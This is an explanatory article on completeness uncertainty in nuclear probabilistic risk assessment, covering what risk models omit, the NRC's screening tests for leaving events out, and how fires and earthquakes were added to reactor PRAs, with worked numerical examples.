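# Completeness Uncertainty and Unmodeled Scenarios in Probabilistic Risk Models

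## What a probabilistic risk model leaves out

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a complex installation will have a serious accident and how much harm the accident will do. Analysts list the accident scenarios they can identify, estimate the probability and consequences of each, and add up the results. The method took shape in defense, spaceflight and nuclear power, where the worst accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. Its first large application to reactors was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers still call WASH-1400. The NRC, which licenses American reactors, now considers PRA results in many of its decisions.

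A probabilistic risk model calculates total risk only from the accident scenarios it lists, so an omitted accident adds nothing to the total, however likely it is. Completeness uncertainty is the uncertainty about risk from contributors that the model does not include.

### A small example

A scenario starts from an initiating event, a disturbance such as a pipe break, and runs through the successes and failures of the safeguards to a safe state or to a defined harm. Suppose that a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in 25 years on average, a frequency of 0.04 per year. (All the numbers in this example are fictional.) The core goes on giving off heat after shutdown and needs cooling, so the plant has two safeguards. A diesel generator should start and power the cooling pumps, but it fails once in 100 attempts. If it does fail, a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam can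 take over, and that pump fails once in 20 attempts. The core suffers damage only if all three things go wrong:

0.04 per year × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00002 per year

That is one accident in 50,000 years. The other two paths, in which the generator starts or the steam pump takes over, end safely.

The second initiating event is a pipe break that drains the cooling water 0.001 times a year. The emergency pumps fail once in 100 attempts, and a reserve water supply fails half the time, so this scenario contributes 0.000005 per year. The sum of the two scenarios' contributions is the plant's core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. It is 0.000025, or 25 accidents in a million reactor-years.

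The Reactor Safety Study did the same thing with thousands of paths. It used an event tree to show the branches that follow each initiating event. It estimated numbers like the generator's 1 in 100 with a fault tree, which starts from the failure of a system and works backward to the faulty valves, operator errors and maintenance errors that could cause it. Fault trees made it possible to estimate the failure probability of a system that had never failed as a whole.

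The multiplication is valid only if 0.05 is the probability that the steam pump fails *given that the generator has already failed*. If one cause can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the true probability may be close to 1. Suppose that once in 10,000 years the site floods deeply enough to cut the power line and disable both the generator and the pump. Flooding alone would then cause 100 accidents per million reactor-years, four times the calculated total. If none of the analysts thought of floods, they would not discover the omission by checking the arithmetic.

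### Risk as a list of triplets

The standard definition of risk in this field has the same structure as the example. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each line of the answer is a triplet ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩, where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set:

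R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In "On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (1981), Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as "probability times consequence", because the formula can rate a rare catastrophe the same as a frequent minor loss. They preferred to keep probability and consequence separate and plot a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of that much damage or more.

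Kaplan and Garrick's table counts as an answer if it holds all the scenarios "we can think of", so the risk depends on who draws up the table. They accepted this and gave an example from Los Angeles, where somebody had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked the man beforehand whether reaching into the mailbox was risky, he would have said of course not. A later form of the definition, in the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), adds a subscript *c*, for "complete", after the closing brace, but provides no way of meeting that requirement.

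Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had already argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this as a valid point about risk analysis but denied that it counted against building reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. That reply works only if the analyses are incomplete to a similar degree. Analysts have probably seen more of the unexpected ways a technology can fail when it has a long accident record than when it is new.

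They also proposed adding one more line to the table, scenario N+1, to cover everything not otherwise listed. This makes the list logically complete and turns the complaint into a question of what probability to give the "other" category. They argued that there is always one piece of evidence, that no such scenario has happened yet, and that Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) can use it to estimate that probability. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current textbook, still presents the extra line as common practice.

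The Reactor Safety Study counted some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. That record rules out very high rates of unlisted accidents but is only weak evidence against moderately high ones. On the usual statistical model, the probability of seeing no unlisted accidents in 200 reactor-years is 99 percent if they happen once in 20,000 reactor-years, and 90 percent if they happen ten times as often. Someone who began with even odds between those two rates would end at 52 to 48 in favor of the lower one.

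Kaplan and Garrick set the number of past occurrences in the "other" category at zero because analysts would have added any unlisted scenario to the list once it occurred. This rule makes the count zero whether surprises are rare or common. A fairer count would include every accident that was off the list on the day it happened, which is closer to what NASA analysts later tried for new launch vehicles. The "other" category, line N+1, also needs both a probability and a consequence. Kaplan and Garrick's Bayesian treatment covers how often an unlisted scenario happens but leaves open how bad it would be.

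### Randomness, ignorance, and three ways to be ignorant

In the fuller version of their definition, Kaplan and Garrick replaced each single probability with a curve. If the plant could be run millions of times, each scenario would occur with some definite frequency. Nobody knows that frequency, so the analyst spreads belief over its possible values. Later guidance distinguishes the same two layers. The frequency reflects aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the world, and the spread of belief reflects epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. More testing of a diesel generator reduces uncertainty about whether it fails once in 100 attempts or once in 60, but will not settle whether it starts tonight.

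A PRA describes randomness, but lack of knowledge needs separate treatment. The NRC's main document on it, NUREG-1855, divides it into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) traces this division to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s. The current definitions come from *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017).

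Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers that go into the model, such as the failure rate of a standby pump. Such failures are rare, so there is little data, and maintenance records do not always show whether a logged fault would have stopped the pump from working in an accident.

Model uncertainty arises when there are several defensible ways to represent something and none is clearly more correct. For example, the seals around the shafts of a pressurized-water reactor's main coolant pumps need their own cooling. Experts have disagreed about how the seals behave when that cooling stops, so an analyst must choose an assumption. Drouin and colleagues concede that there is no sharp border between model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty, since changing a parameter is a small change to the model.

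Completeness uncertainty concerns contributors to risk that the model omits. For example, a plant may have no earthquake analysis, or its owner may have decided not to model accidents during shutdown.

Analysts have methods for handling uncertainties inside the model. They give each parameter a probability distribution and compute how much the final figure varies as a result. They also rerun the calculation with different assumptions about the seals to see whether the result changes. Neither method can account for an earthquake that the model omits, because the calculation has no term for it.

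### Known and unknown omissions

Drouin and colleagues divide completeness uncertainty again, by whether anybody is aware of the gap. Analysts leave out known contributors for quite different reasons. Sometimes no method exists, or specialists cannot agree on one, as with the effects of aging equipment and of how an organization runs its plant. Sometimes money is short. Sometimes the analysts believe that the contribution is negligible, a belief they can check with the numerical tests that regulators accept for leaving events out. An unknown omission is a contributor that nobody has recognized. (The guidance also puts phenomena of unrecognized existence among its examples of *known* incompleteness, which looks like a slip. They belong with the unknown.)

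Drouin and colleagues write that a lack of completeness is better understood as a limit on the model's scope than as an uncertainty in itself. A plant's owners may be certain that their PRA omits earthquakes, but this omission leaves them unsure of the full range of contributors to the plant's risk. The distinction matters because an analyst can respond to a limit of scope by extending the model, or by showing that the risk from the missing item is small even in a worst credible case. Both remedies require knowing what is missing. For unknown omissions, Drouin and colleagues refer the reader to safety margins and other protections that do not depend on a list of identified scenarios.

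"Full scope" therefore covers less than the term suggests. The NRC's licensing guidance defines a PRA as a quantitative assessment of the *identified* risk, and describes scope by operating mode and hazard group (internal events, internal floods, earthquakes, internal fires, high winds and external flooding). A recent NRC study by Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) is about as broad as any so far, covering two reactors at one site, along with the spent fuel pools and dry storage casks, under all internal and external hazards and in every operating mode. Such a study can fill the known gaps in each category, but nobody can tell from the categories what is missing from all of them.

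### Risk coverage and list coverage

The pieces fit into one line:

total risk = modeled risk + known omissions + unknown omissions

Each term has to use the same measure, such as core damage frequency. Adding is legitimate provided that no accident appears in two terms, and the NRC adds the average results for separate hazards in the same way. Risk coverage, written C, is then the modeled share:

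C = modeled risk ÷ total risk

In the example, the two listed scenarios contribute 25 accidents per million reactor-years and the flood contributes 100. If no other scenarios contribute, C is 25 ÷ 125, or 0.2.

List coverage is often used in place of C. It is the share of possible scenarios that appear on the list, whatever their probability or severity. The two can differ widely. A list with 90 of 100 possible scenarios has a list coverage of 90 percent, but if the missing ten carry four fifths of the risk, C is again 0.2. Conversely, a list of a handful of scenarios out of thousands can have a C near 1 if those few carry nearly all the risk. List coverage is also hard to count. As Kaplan and Garrick noted, "pipe break" is a category that includes breaks of many kinds and sizes, so an analyst can lengthen the list by dividing such categories more finely, without changing C.

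Nor can anyone read C off the uncertainty band that accompanies a PRA result. Suppose the analysts of the example plant carry their parameter uncertainties through and report 25 accidents per million reactor-years, with a 90 percent band from 15 to 40. Here are three plants for which that report would come out word for word the same:

| Omitted risk (per million reactor-years) | Total risk | C | Is the total inside the band of 15 to 40? |
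|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 25 | 50 | 0.50 | No |
| 100 | 125 | 0.20 | No |

If the owners then test their generators for ten more years and narrow the band to between 23 and 27, C does not change in any row. The better data make the figure for the listed scenarios more precise, but a reader who takes the band to describe the plant's total risk will become more confident without being better informed.

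C can't be calculated directly because its denominator includes unknown contributions. Analysts can argue that C is probably high, or they can put an upper bound on the total, which gives a lower bound on C. The dispute over the Reactor Safety Study was partly about how much such arguments can establish.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The Reactor Safety Study took three years and about 70 person-years of work under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, a government safety official, asking before it began, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction.

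The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) acknowledged that its analysts could not prove they had considered every accident sequence, but they thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk. Their best argument worked backward from the harm. They had located all the significant radioactive material on a plant site, a large release was possible only if the fuel melted, and they knew the physics by which fuel melts. This is a good argument, and it narrows the search to sequences that end in melted fuel, but it doesn't show how many such sequences there are.

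After heavy criticism, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but criticized how it had been carried out. They could not tell whether the core melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bands were too narrow. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group thought Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty but had no reason to think it had understated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, a reply from the consultants Science Applications, Inc., estimated that the average result was most likely 12 times too high and found that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Even if that is right,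 it does not show that the list of accidents was complete, because pessimistic numbers for the listed accidents can offset missing ones in the total.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that completeness requires reasonable assurance that the omissions are small, since no one can build a mathematically complete set of trees. They therefore dismissed the objection that every analysis is incomplete by definition. They called a contribution significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more, which means a significant omission leaves coverage, C, at 0.5 or below. Even by this lenient standard, they were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human action contributed as little as the study claimed.

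The group split over sequences nobody had identified. No new sequence found in the three years since publication had doubled or trebled the estimated risk, and some members concluded that the unidentified ones would add a small multiple at most. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel went further in a footnote, questioning whether, for anything as complex as a nuclear plant, the method could give high confidence that all the known and unknown sequences together were well below the limit set by operating experience. That limit was loose. The calculated core melt rate was a little less than a hundred times lower than the lowest rate that several hundred reactor-years without a melt could exclude, so on the operating record alone C might have been as low as a few percent.

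## Deciding which events may be left out

Every PRA leaves out some events that its analysts know about. Most omit pipe failures from the fault trees for safety systems, and a PRA for a desert plant would not include an event tree for avalanches. Analysts use screening to separate harmless omissions from those that would distort the total risk estimate. They screen out an item when a stated test shows that its contribution is negligible.

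NUREG-1855, by Drouin and colleagues, includes the NRC's procedure for plant owners who want permission to make a change and are using a PRA to argue that it is safe. The owner's analysts identify what the PRA lacks for that purpose. They try to dismiss each missing item with a qualitative argument and, if that fails, with a calculation. Any item they can't dismiss generally has to be added to the model, unless the owner narrows the proposal so that the item is no longer relevant.

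### Finding the missing scope

The analysts start from the proposed change. Suppose an owner wants permission to take a cooling pump out of service for two weeks at a time instead of one. The analysts trace which equipment and operator actions the change affects, and then which hazards and operating modes involve them. If the new rule applies only while the reactor is producing power, the PRA can leave out accidents during shutdown. If operators would also need the pump after an earthquake and the PRA doesn't cover earthquakes, the analysts have to address that gap.

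Drouin and colleagues consider an omission significant when including the item could change the decision. The same gap can therefore matter for one proposal but not another. The closer the modeled risk is to the NRC's acceptance limit, the more convincing the argument for an omission has to be. Analysts also need to recheck old screening decisions for each new proposal. For example, an owner may have dismissed debris thrown by tornadoes because barriers protect the equipment, but that reasoning fails during any job that requires a crew to move a barrier.

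Some gaps in a PRA don't need to be filled. For example, owners can use a PRA that omits pipe failures to choose which stretches of pipe to inspect, because analysts can rank each stretch by the other components on it, which the PRA does include.

### Qualitative tests

Qualitative screening usually comes first. Drouin and colleagues give these examples of acceptable grounds for leaving out an event or hazard:

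- It does not force the plant to shut down, and it does not affect any equipment that operators would need in an accident.
- It cannot happen close enough to the plant to affect it, taking into account the range of sizes it can have.
- It would not lead to core damage within the period that the model covers (24 hours, for instance) or later, even if nobody took any further measures after that period.
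- Another part of the PRA already includes it.

The last ground justifies leaving out many severe weather events. Severe hail can cut off a plant's outside power, but Lin (2014), in *Insights from the Analyses of Other External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants*, notes that the PRA's ordinary figures for power failures already cover such cases. Lin also screens out the fouling of water intakes by mussels and algae, because the growth is slow and staff can monitor and treat it. This is plausible but depends on staff treating the growth properly. When a scenario involves an accident already under way, Drouin and colleagues do not let analysts dismiss it merely because operators might recover from it. They want a calculation that includes the chance that the operators fail.

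The analysts have to repeat the qualitative tests for each operating mode, since an event that is harmless at full power may not be during shutdown. They also have to walk through the plant to confirm that it is laid out as they assumed. If the plant has not been built yet, they can only interview the designers and check the drawings.

Drouin and colleagues do not accept compliance with a plant's design basis or the Standard Review Plan as a reason to omit a hazard, because a hazard that meets the design requirements may still fail the numerical tests. The design basis is the set of conditions that the plant's designers had to show it could withstand, and the Standard Review Plan is the manual that NRC staff use to check such claims. Suppose a flood wall holds back every flood up to the design height, and a higher flood comes once in 20,000 years and always leads to core damage. The plant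 meets its design basis, yet floods contribute 50 core-damaging accidents per million reactor-years, fifty times the usual limit for screening out an external hazard.

Engineers often set the design-basis event for a natural hazard at a "probable maximum" derived from historical records. Lin notes that a larger event may be possible, a point engineers took more seriously after the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi.

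### From bounding to realistic estimates

If qualitative tests can't rule out an event, analysts can begin their calculations with a bounding analysis, in which they use the highest credible frequency and the worst credible outcome. For a fire in one room, they would count every fire that could start there, assume that each one destroys everything in the room, and assume that the sprinklers don't help. If even this estimate is below the limit, they can leave the event out.

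Suppose that fires start in a room once in 1,000 years, and that losing everything in it would leave one chance in 1,000 of core damage. The bounding estimate is 0.001 × 0.001, or one accident per million reactor-years. The limit for a single fire compartment is a tenth of that, so the room stays in. The analysts may then drop the pretense that every fire destroys the room. If a cautious fire model shows that only one ignition in 20 could damage anything important, the estimate falls to 0.05 per million reactor-years, which is below the limit. (The compartment must also meet a tighter limit on large early releases of radioactivity, meaning large releases that happen before people nearby can get away.)

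The second estimate is conservative but not bounding, because it is higher than a best estimate but lower than the worst credible figure. Likewise, for operators, a bounding analysis sets the probability of human error to 1, while a conservative one uses a pessimistic figure below 1. Drouin and colleagues require any part of a conservative estimate that is not pessimistic to be realistic, since an optimistic figure would offset some of the caution elsewhere.

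If conservative estimates for an item are still too high to leave it out, analysts can analyze it realistically, using ordinary PRA methods only as far as they need to. They might first check whether the initiating event is rare enough to drop and, if it isn't, whether they can drop some of the sequences that follow from it. This can lead to a full best-estimate analysis, in which case screening has saved little work.

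All of these estimates have to cover the whole item. If a PRA omits pipe breaks and the analysts examine only breaks between 8 and 24 inches across, their estimate is not a bound, because a smaller or larger break might be worse. The frequency also has to be the total for all the omitted breaks, not just one typical break.

### Numerical tests

The main numerical tests from Drouin and colleagues are below. A frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year means once in a million reactor-years. "Internal events" are mostly equipment failures and operator errors inside the plant, and a "train" is a set of equipment that can do a safety job by itself.

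| Item | Limit | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Below 10⁻⁶ per year | Also below 10% of the core damage frequency from internal events; core damage requires at least two trains to fail independently of the event |
| Initiating event | Below 10⁻⁷ per year | Also below 1% of the core damage frequency from internal events; the event does not bypass or break the containment building or damage the core directly |
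| Initiating event | Below 10⁻⁸ per year | None |
| External hazard | Core damage frequency from the design-basis hazard below 10⁻⁶ per year | Demonstrably conservative analysis; smaller versions of the hazard must also pass |
| External hazard | Design-basis hazard less frequent than 10⁻⁵ per year | Chance of core damage if it happens below 0.1; the other conditions are the same |
| Accident sequence | Below 1% of the core damage frequency for its hazard | All screened sequences together below 5% |

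For initiating events, the limit applies to how often the event happens, not how often it damages the core, so the limit in the first row can be fairly high. If an event happens once in a million years and each of two independent trains fails once in 100 attempts, the event damages the core once in 10 billion years. For an event in the second row, only one train may be available to prevent core damage, so the limit is ten times lower. The two external-hazard tests have the same limit, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 is 10⁻⁶.

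Analysts may also drop a hazard if it is at most a hundredth as frequent as one already in the model and cannot have worse consequences, provided that they have allowed for the uncertainty in both frequencies.

The 5 percent limit on all screened sequences combined takes precedence over the 1 percent limit on each. Without it, analysts could leave out any amount of risk as long as each sequence stayed under 1 percent.

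### A worked example

A fictional plant has a core damage frequency from internal events of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Ten percent of that is 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 percent is 2 × 10⁻⁷.

An electrical fault happens 5 × 10⁻⁷ times a year and damages the core only if two independent trains then fail. The analysts may leave the fault out because its frequency is below the threshold of 10⁻⁶ per year and core damage would require those two further failures.

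A rupture in a pipe that leads out of the containment building happens only 8 × 10⁻⁸ times a year, less than a sixth as often as the electrical fault, but it must stay in the model. It fails the 10⁻⁶ test because just one further train failure would lead to core damage, and it fails the 10⁻⁷ test because it bypasses containment. It is also too frequent for the unconditional limit of 10⁻⁸.

The rule about containment makes sense when we consider large releases. Even if the rupture always led to core damage, it would add only 0.4 percent to the plant's core damage frequency. But if the frequency of large early releases from all other causes is 10⁻⁶ per year, the rupture could add as much as 8 percent to it.

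Finally, the analysts want to drop twenty accident sequences that each contribute 0.4 percent of the core damage frequency, or 8 × 10⁻⁸ per year. Each is below the 1 percent limit for individual sequences, but together they contribute 8 percent, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which exceeds the cumulative limit of 5 percent, or 10⁻⁶ per year. Restoring eight of them would reduce the omitted share to 4.8 percent. Drouin and colleagues, however, prescribe lowering the limit for individual sequences, which would restore all twenty because they are the same size.

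### Items that survive screening

If an item fails every test, the next step depends partly on whether the NRC has endorsed a technical standard for modeling it. If there is no such standard, the owner may submit the conservative estimate as part of the case. If there is one and the item could affect the decision, the owner has to build a proper model of the item or change the proposal. For example, an owner without a fire model could limit the change to equipment that does not help control the effects of a fire. The change would then leave the risk from fire the same, however large that risk is.

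Adding the conservative estimate to the total is safe if the PRA is used only to check whether the total is below a limit. But owners also use PRAs to rank equipment by importance, and an exaggerated fire estimate would push fire equipment up the ranking and could hide equipment that matters more.

### What the NRC and the PRA standard now require

The NRC sets out its general position on PRA quality in Regulatory Guide 1.200, Revision 3, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020). The NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, updated in August 2025, shows this revision as the latest. NRC staff had released a draft of a fourth revision, *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), but stated that it was not an official position.

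The 2020 guide has the same two numerical tests for external hazards as NUREG-1855. It also lets an owner leave out a hazard that meets the criteria in the 1975 or a later edition of the Standard Review Plan. This contradicts NUREG-1855, which the guide recommends for treating uncertainty. An owner could cite the guide to leave out a hazard without estimating its frequency. The reasoning in NUREG-1855 is better, and an owner who runs the numerical tests anyway will satisfy both documents.

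The guide is stricter about fires. When analysts screen out a fire compartment by calculation, they skip the detailed modeling, but the NRC has them keep the rough estimate in the plant's total fire risk. They also reconsider the compartment when they study fires that spread from room to room. This saves work without leaving the compartment's risk out of the total, and there seems to be little reason not to do the same wherever analysts have a numerical estimate.

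The current American PRA standard, ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), has a single set of screening criteria. Earlier editions scattered the criteria among the parts for different hazards. ASME and ANS consolidated them in 2022, and the 2024 edition is mostly an editorial revision. The NRC's 2020 guide endorses the 2009 edition, which predates the consolidation.

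The guide also tells analysts to adjust the numerical limits for new reactors with much lower risk, such as those with a core damage frequency from internal events below 10⁻⁶ per year. Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, has a frequency of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The ordinary limit would let analysts drop an external hazard that contributed 9 × 10⁻⁷, more than twice as much as all the internal events together.

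For the newest reactors, the limit for an external hazard therefore falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁸ per year, and analysts must study solar flares, meteorites and supervolcanoes that they could dismiss at older plants. In *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV*, Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), who work for Westinghouse, argue that this work takes a lot of engineering time and makes nobody safer. One of their proposals is to compare each hazard with the risk from all hazards instead of internal events alone, which would raise the AP1000's limit to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. That change is reasonable, though their preliminary estimate for meteorites, about 6 × 10⁻⁸, would still be over the limit.

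They also propose leaving out events that would devastate a whole region or the planet, since a reactor accident would hardly matter by comparison. For instance, they put the frequency of a super-eruption at Yellowstone at 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year and would omit it even for a plant within 60 miles. Omitting such events may be a sensible use of engineers' time, but it doesn't show that they contribute negligibly to core damage. Analysts who leave them out should state that their PRA covers only accidents in which the reactor adds significantly to the harm.

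### How screening goes wrong

The simplest error is to divide scenarios too finely. A sequence that contributes 6 percent of the core damage frequency is too large to omit under the 1 percent test, but if an analyst splits it into ten variants by the exact valve that sticks, each contributes 0.6 percent and may be omitted. The cumulative limit prevents the analyst from omitting all ten. It would not prevent the omission of a 3 percent sequence split into five parts if nothing else were left out, but the resulting error would be small.

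A second error is to examine only the most severe version of a hazard. Suppose that a plant's design-basis flood occurs once in a million years and has a 5 percent chance of damaging the core. It contributes 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, well under the limit. A flood that occurs once in 100 years might have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the core, but it would contribute 10⁻⁵ per year, ten times the limit. Drouin and colleagues therefore forbid dropping a hazard until the analysts have checked its smaller and more frequent versions.

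Meteorites are a less obvious case. In the estimate by Fiely and colleagues, objects more than 1.5 kilometers across contribute about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per year, which would pass even the tightened limit. Objects of 25 to 50 meters contribute 3 × 10⁻⁸, about half of the total. (They assume that a 100-mile-an-hour wind from the blast is enough to wreck the plant, and concede that a modern one could probably withstand more.)

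The frequencies themselves may be little better than guesses. Lin warns that the uncertainty becomes "uncomfortably high" for natural events larger than any on record. Fiely and colleagues had to estimate how often a solar flare larger than any observed would strike, using about 400 years of sunspot records that contained none. They used a standard formula that counts zero events as half an event, which gives 0.5 ÷ 400, or 0.00125 per year. Under the same statistical model, the 90 percent range runs from about 5 in a million to 5 in a thousand per year. A thousandfold range is of little use to an analyst who needs to show that a hazard is below 10⁻⁸.

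Their next step is weaker still. They multiply the frequency by a chance of core damage of about one in a million, the same order of magnitude they use for a flare that only cuts off outside power. Yet they assume that the larger flare also damages the plant's control electronics. If this damage raised that chance to one in 10,000, the contribution would be more than ten times the limit instead of an eighth of it.

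Common-cause failures like this one can undermine other tests too. The test for the electrical fault in the worked example relied on two trains failing independently. But an earthquake can break identical pumps at once, and failure of a shared suction pipe can cut off water to two systems. Drouin and colleagues ask analysts to look for such links before screening anything, and they do not apply the usual 1 percent rule for components to any component that several systems share.

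Drouin and colleagues also recommend giving the human errors in a scenario a combined probability of at least one in 100,000, unless a detailed study of how the errors depend on each other justifies a lower figure. If a scenario requires three operator errors, each with a probability of one in 1,000, multiplying them gives one in a billion, which is low enough to leave out almost any scenario. But that figure is too low if the errors have a common cause, such as an operator falling ill.

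Even flawless screening deals only with known omissions, because analysts can't test an item that nobody has named. The overlooked flood in the first example plant would never have been tested. To make such oversights less likely, the NRC has analysts work through a standard list of natural and human-caused hazards before they discard any, but the list contains only hazards already recognized.

The same limit applies within each item, because a bounding analysis takes the worst of the *known* outcomes, and Drouin and colleagues define a credible outcome partly as one that relevant experts can believe. If the screened sequences for a hazard stay below 5 percent and nothing else is missing, the risk coverage, C, for that hazard is at least about 0.95, but no screening test can show that nothing else is missing.

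## How accidents added fires, earthquakes, floods and shutdown to nuclear models

The first reactor PRAs concentrated on equipment failures and operator errors inside a single reactor running at full power. The analysts knew that fires, floods and earthquakes could damage a plant and that a reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, but they estimated these risks roughly or left them out. Over the next fifty years, accidents and new studies led analysts to add them to the models one class at a time.

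The NRC's Level 3 PRA project, the study by Cooper and colleagues of a site with two reactors, is the best measure of the difference this makes. (A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage, a Level 2 PRA continues to the release of radioactivity, and a Level 3 PRA continues to the harm to people.) The project began in 2011 and produced 21 draft reports before its summary volume, which the agency released for comment in May 2026 through its *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026). For one reactor at full power, equipment failures, operator errors and burst pipes contribute 65 core-damaging accidents per million reactor-years. Adding fires, earthquakes and high winds raises the total to 151.

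### Fires

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam sealing the opening. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Its operators used pumps meant for other jobs to keep the core covered with water. A fault tree would have shown those cooling systems as separate safeguards, but their cables ran through the same space.

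The final Reactor Safety Study came out seven months later. It used this one fire to make a rough estimate that fires added about a fifth to the frequency of core melts. Fuller analyses followed in 1981 and 1982, in PRAs of the Zion plant near Chicago and the Indian Point plant near New York. The NRC was considering whether reactors so close to large cities needed extra safeguards, and the owners hired Garrick's consulting firm to estimate the risk. At Indian Point, fires and earthquakes were among the largest contributors to the estimated risk of core damage.

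The current method dates from 2005, when EPRI and NRC published *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire PRA Methodology for Nuclear Power Facilities*, which engineers call NUREG/CR-6850. (EPRI is the American electricity industry's research institute.) For each fire scenario, analysts multiply four numbers:

ignition frequency × chance that the fire is severe × chance that nobody puts it out in time × chance of core damage given what burns

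Suppose an electrical cabinet catches fire once in 1,000 years, one in 10 of those fires is big enough to reach the cables above it, and one in 5 of those burns long enough to destroy them. If losing the cables leaves a 1 in 50 chance of core damage, the scenario contributes 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years.

The last factor takes the most work because analysts have to find out which cables pass through each room and what each one does. A burned cable can stop a pump. It can also short-circuit and open a valve that should have stayed shut, and a model of ordinary equipment failures may have no branch for that.

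Fires contribute 61 accidents per million reactor-years in the Level 3 project, about 40 percent of the total at full power. Fire PRA also matters in regulation, since about half of American plants have adopted a fire protection standard that relies on it, according to Weerakkody in *Using An Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making Process to Address High Energy Arcing Fault*.

The same paper describes a later correction involving high-energy arcing faults, which are electrical discharges strong enough to blow open a switchgear cabinet or a bus duct, the metal casing around heavy conductors. By 2013 an international database held 48 of these faults, about a tenth of all the fires in it. One of the worst happened in 2001 at Maanshan in Taiwan, where an arc destroyed one of a reactor's two emergency power supplies and cut the other off from the grid. The diesel generator for the second supply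 then failed for an unrelated reason, leaving the reactor without alternating current for about two hours.

International tests suggested that NUREG/CR-6850 was wrong about how far arc damage spreads. NRC staff therefore compared its method with an updated one at two plants. At the first plant, the estimated contribution of arcing faults fell from 14 to 2.2 accidents per million reactor-years. Arcs there are short, and the old method had assumed that they destroyed cables even inside protective barriers. At the second plant, the estimate rose from 0.5 to 34, almost entirely because arcs in bus ducts could reach more cables than the old method had assumed.

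The staff had analyzed the second plant in less detail, so 34 may be too high, and they concluded that the overall change did not call for new requirements. Still, arcing faults were already on the list at both plants. A model can include a scenario but count only a small part of its risk if the analysts assume too small an area of damage.

### Earthquakes

Analysts added earthquakes to PRA without a reactor accident prompting them. Early analysts had given earthquakes little weight because engineers design every plant to withstand a specified earthquake. In the Zion and Indian Point studies, analysts examined what stronger earthquakes would do.

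They combined two curves. The hazard curve shows how often the ground at the site will shake harder than each level, usually measured as peak acceleration in units of *g*, the acceleration of gravity. The fragility curve shows how likely a given component is to fail at each level. Its usual form is:

P(failure at acceleration a) = Φ( ln(a ÷ A) ÷ β )

Here A is the acceleration at which the component has an even chance of failing, β measures how uncertain that is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tank with A = 0.9 g and β = 0.4 has a 7 percent chance of failing at 0.5 g and an 82 percent chance at 1.3 g. Analysts put these probabilities into the plant's fault trees and event trees to get the chance of core damage at each level of shaking. They multiply each chance by the frequency of shaking at that level and add up the results.

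The Level 3 project divides earthquakes into eight bands. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, list how often each band occurs, and Cooper and colleagues give its share of the seismic core damage frequency. The chance of core damage in each band follows by division. (The last row combines the top two bands.)

| Peak acceleration | Earthquakes per million years | Chance of core damage | Core-damaging accidents per million reactor-years |
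|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 g | 1,640 | 0.08% | 1.30 |
| 0.3–0.5 g | 219 | 0.6% | 1.22 |
| 0.5–0.7 g | 48 | 3.4% | 1.62 |
| 0.7–0.9 g | 13 | 18% | 2.43 |
| 0.9–1.1 g | 4.3 | 53% | 2.25 |
| 1.1–1.5 g | 1.9 | 91% | 1.75 |
| Above 1.5 g | 0.25 | 96% | 0.24 |

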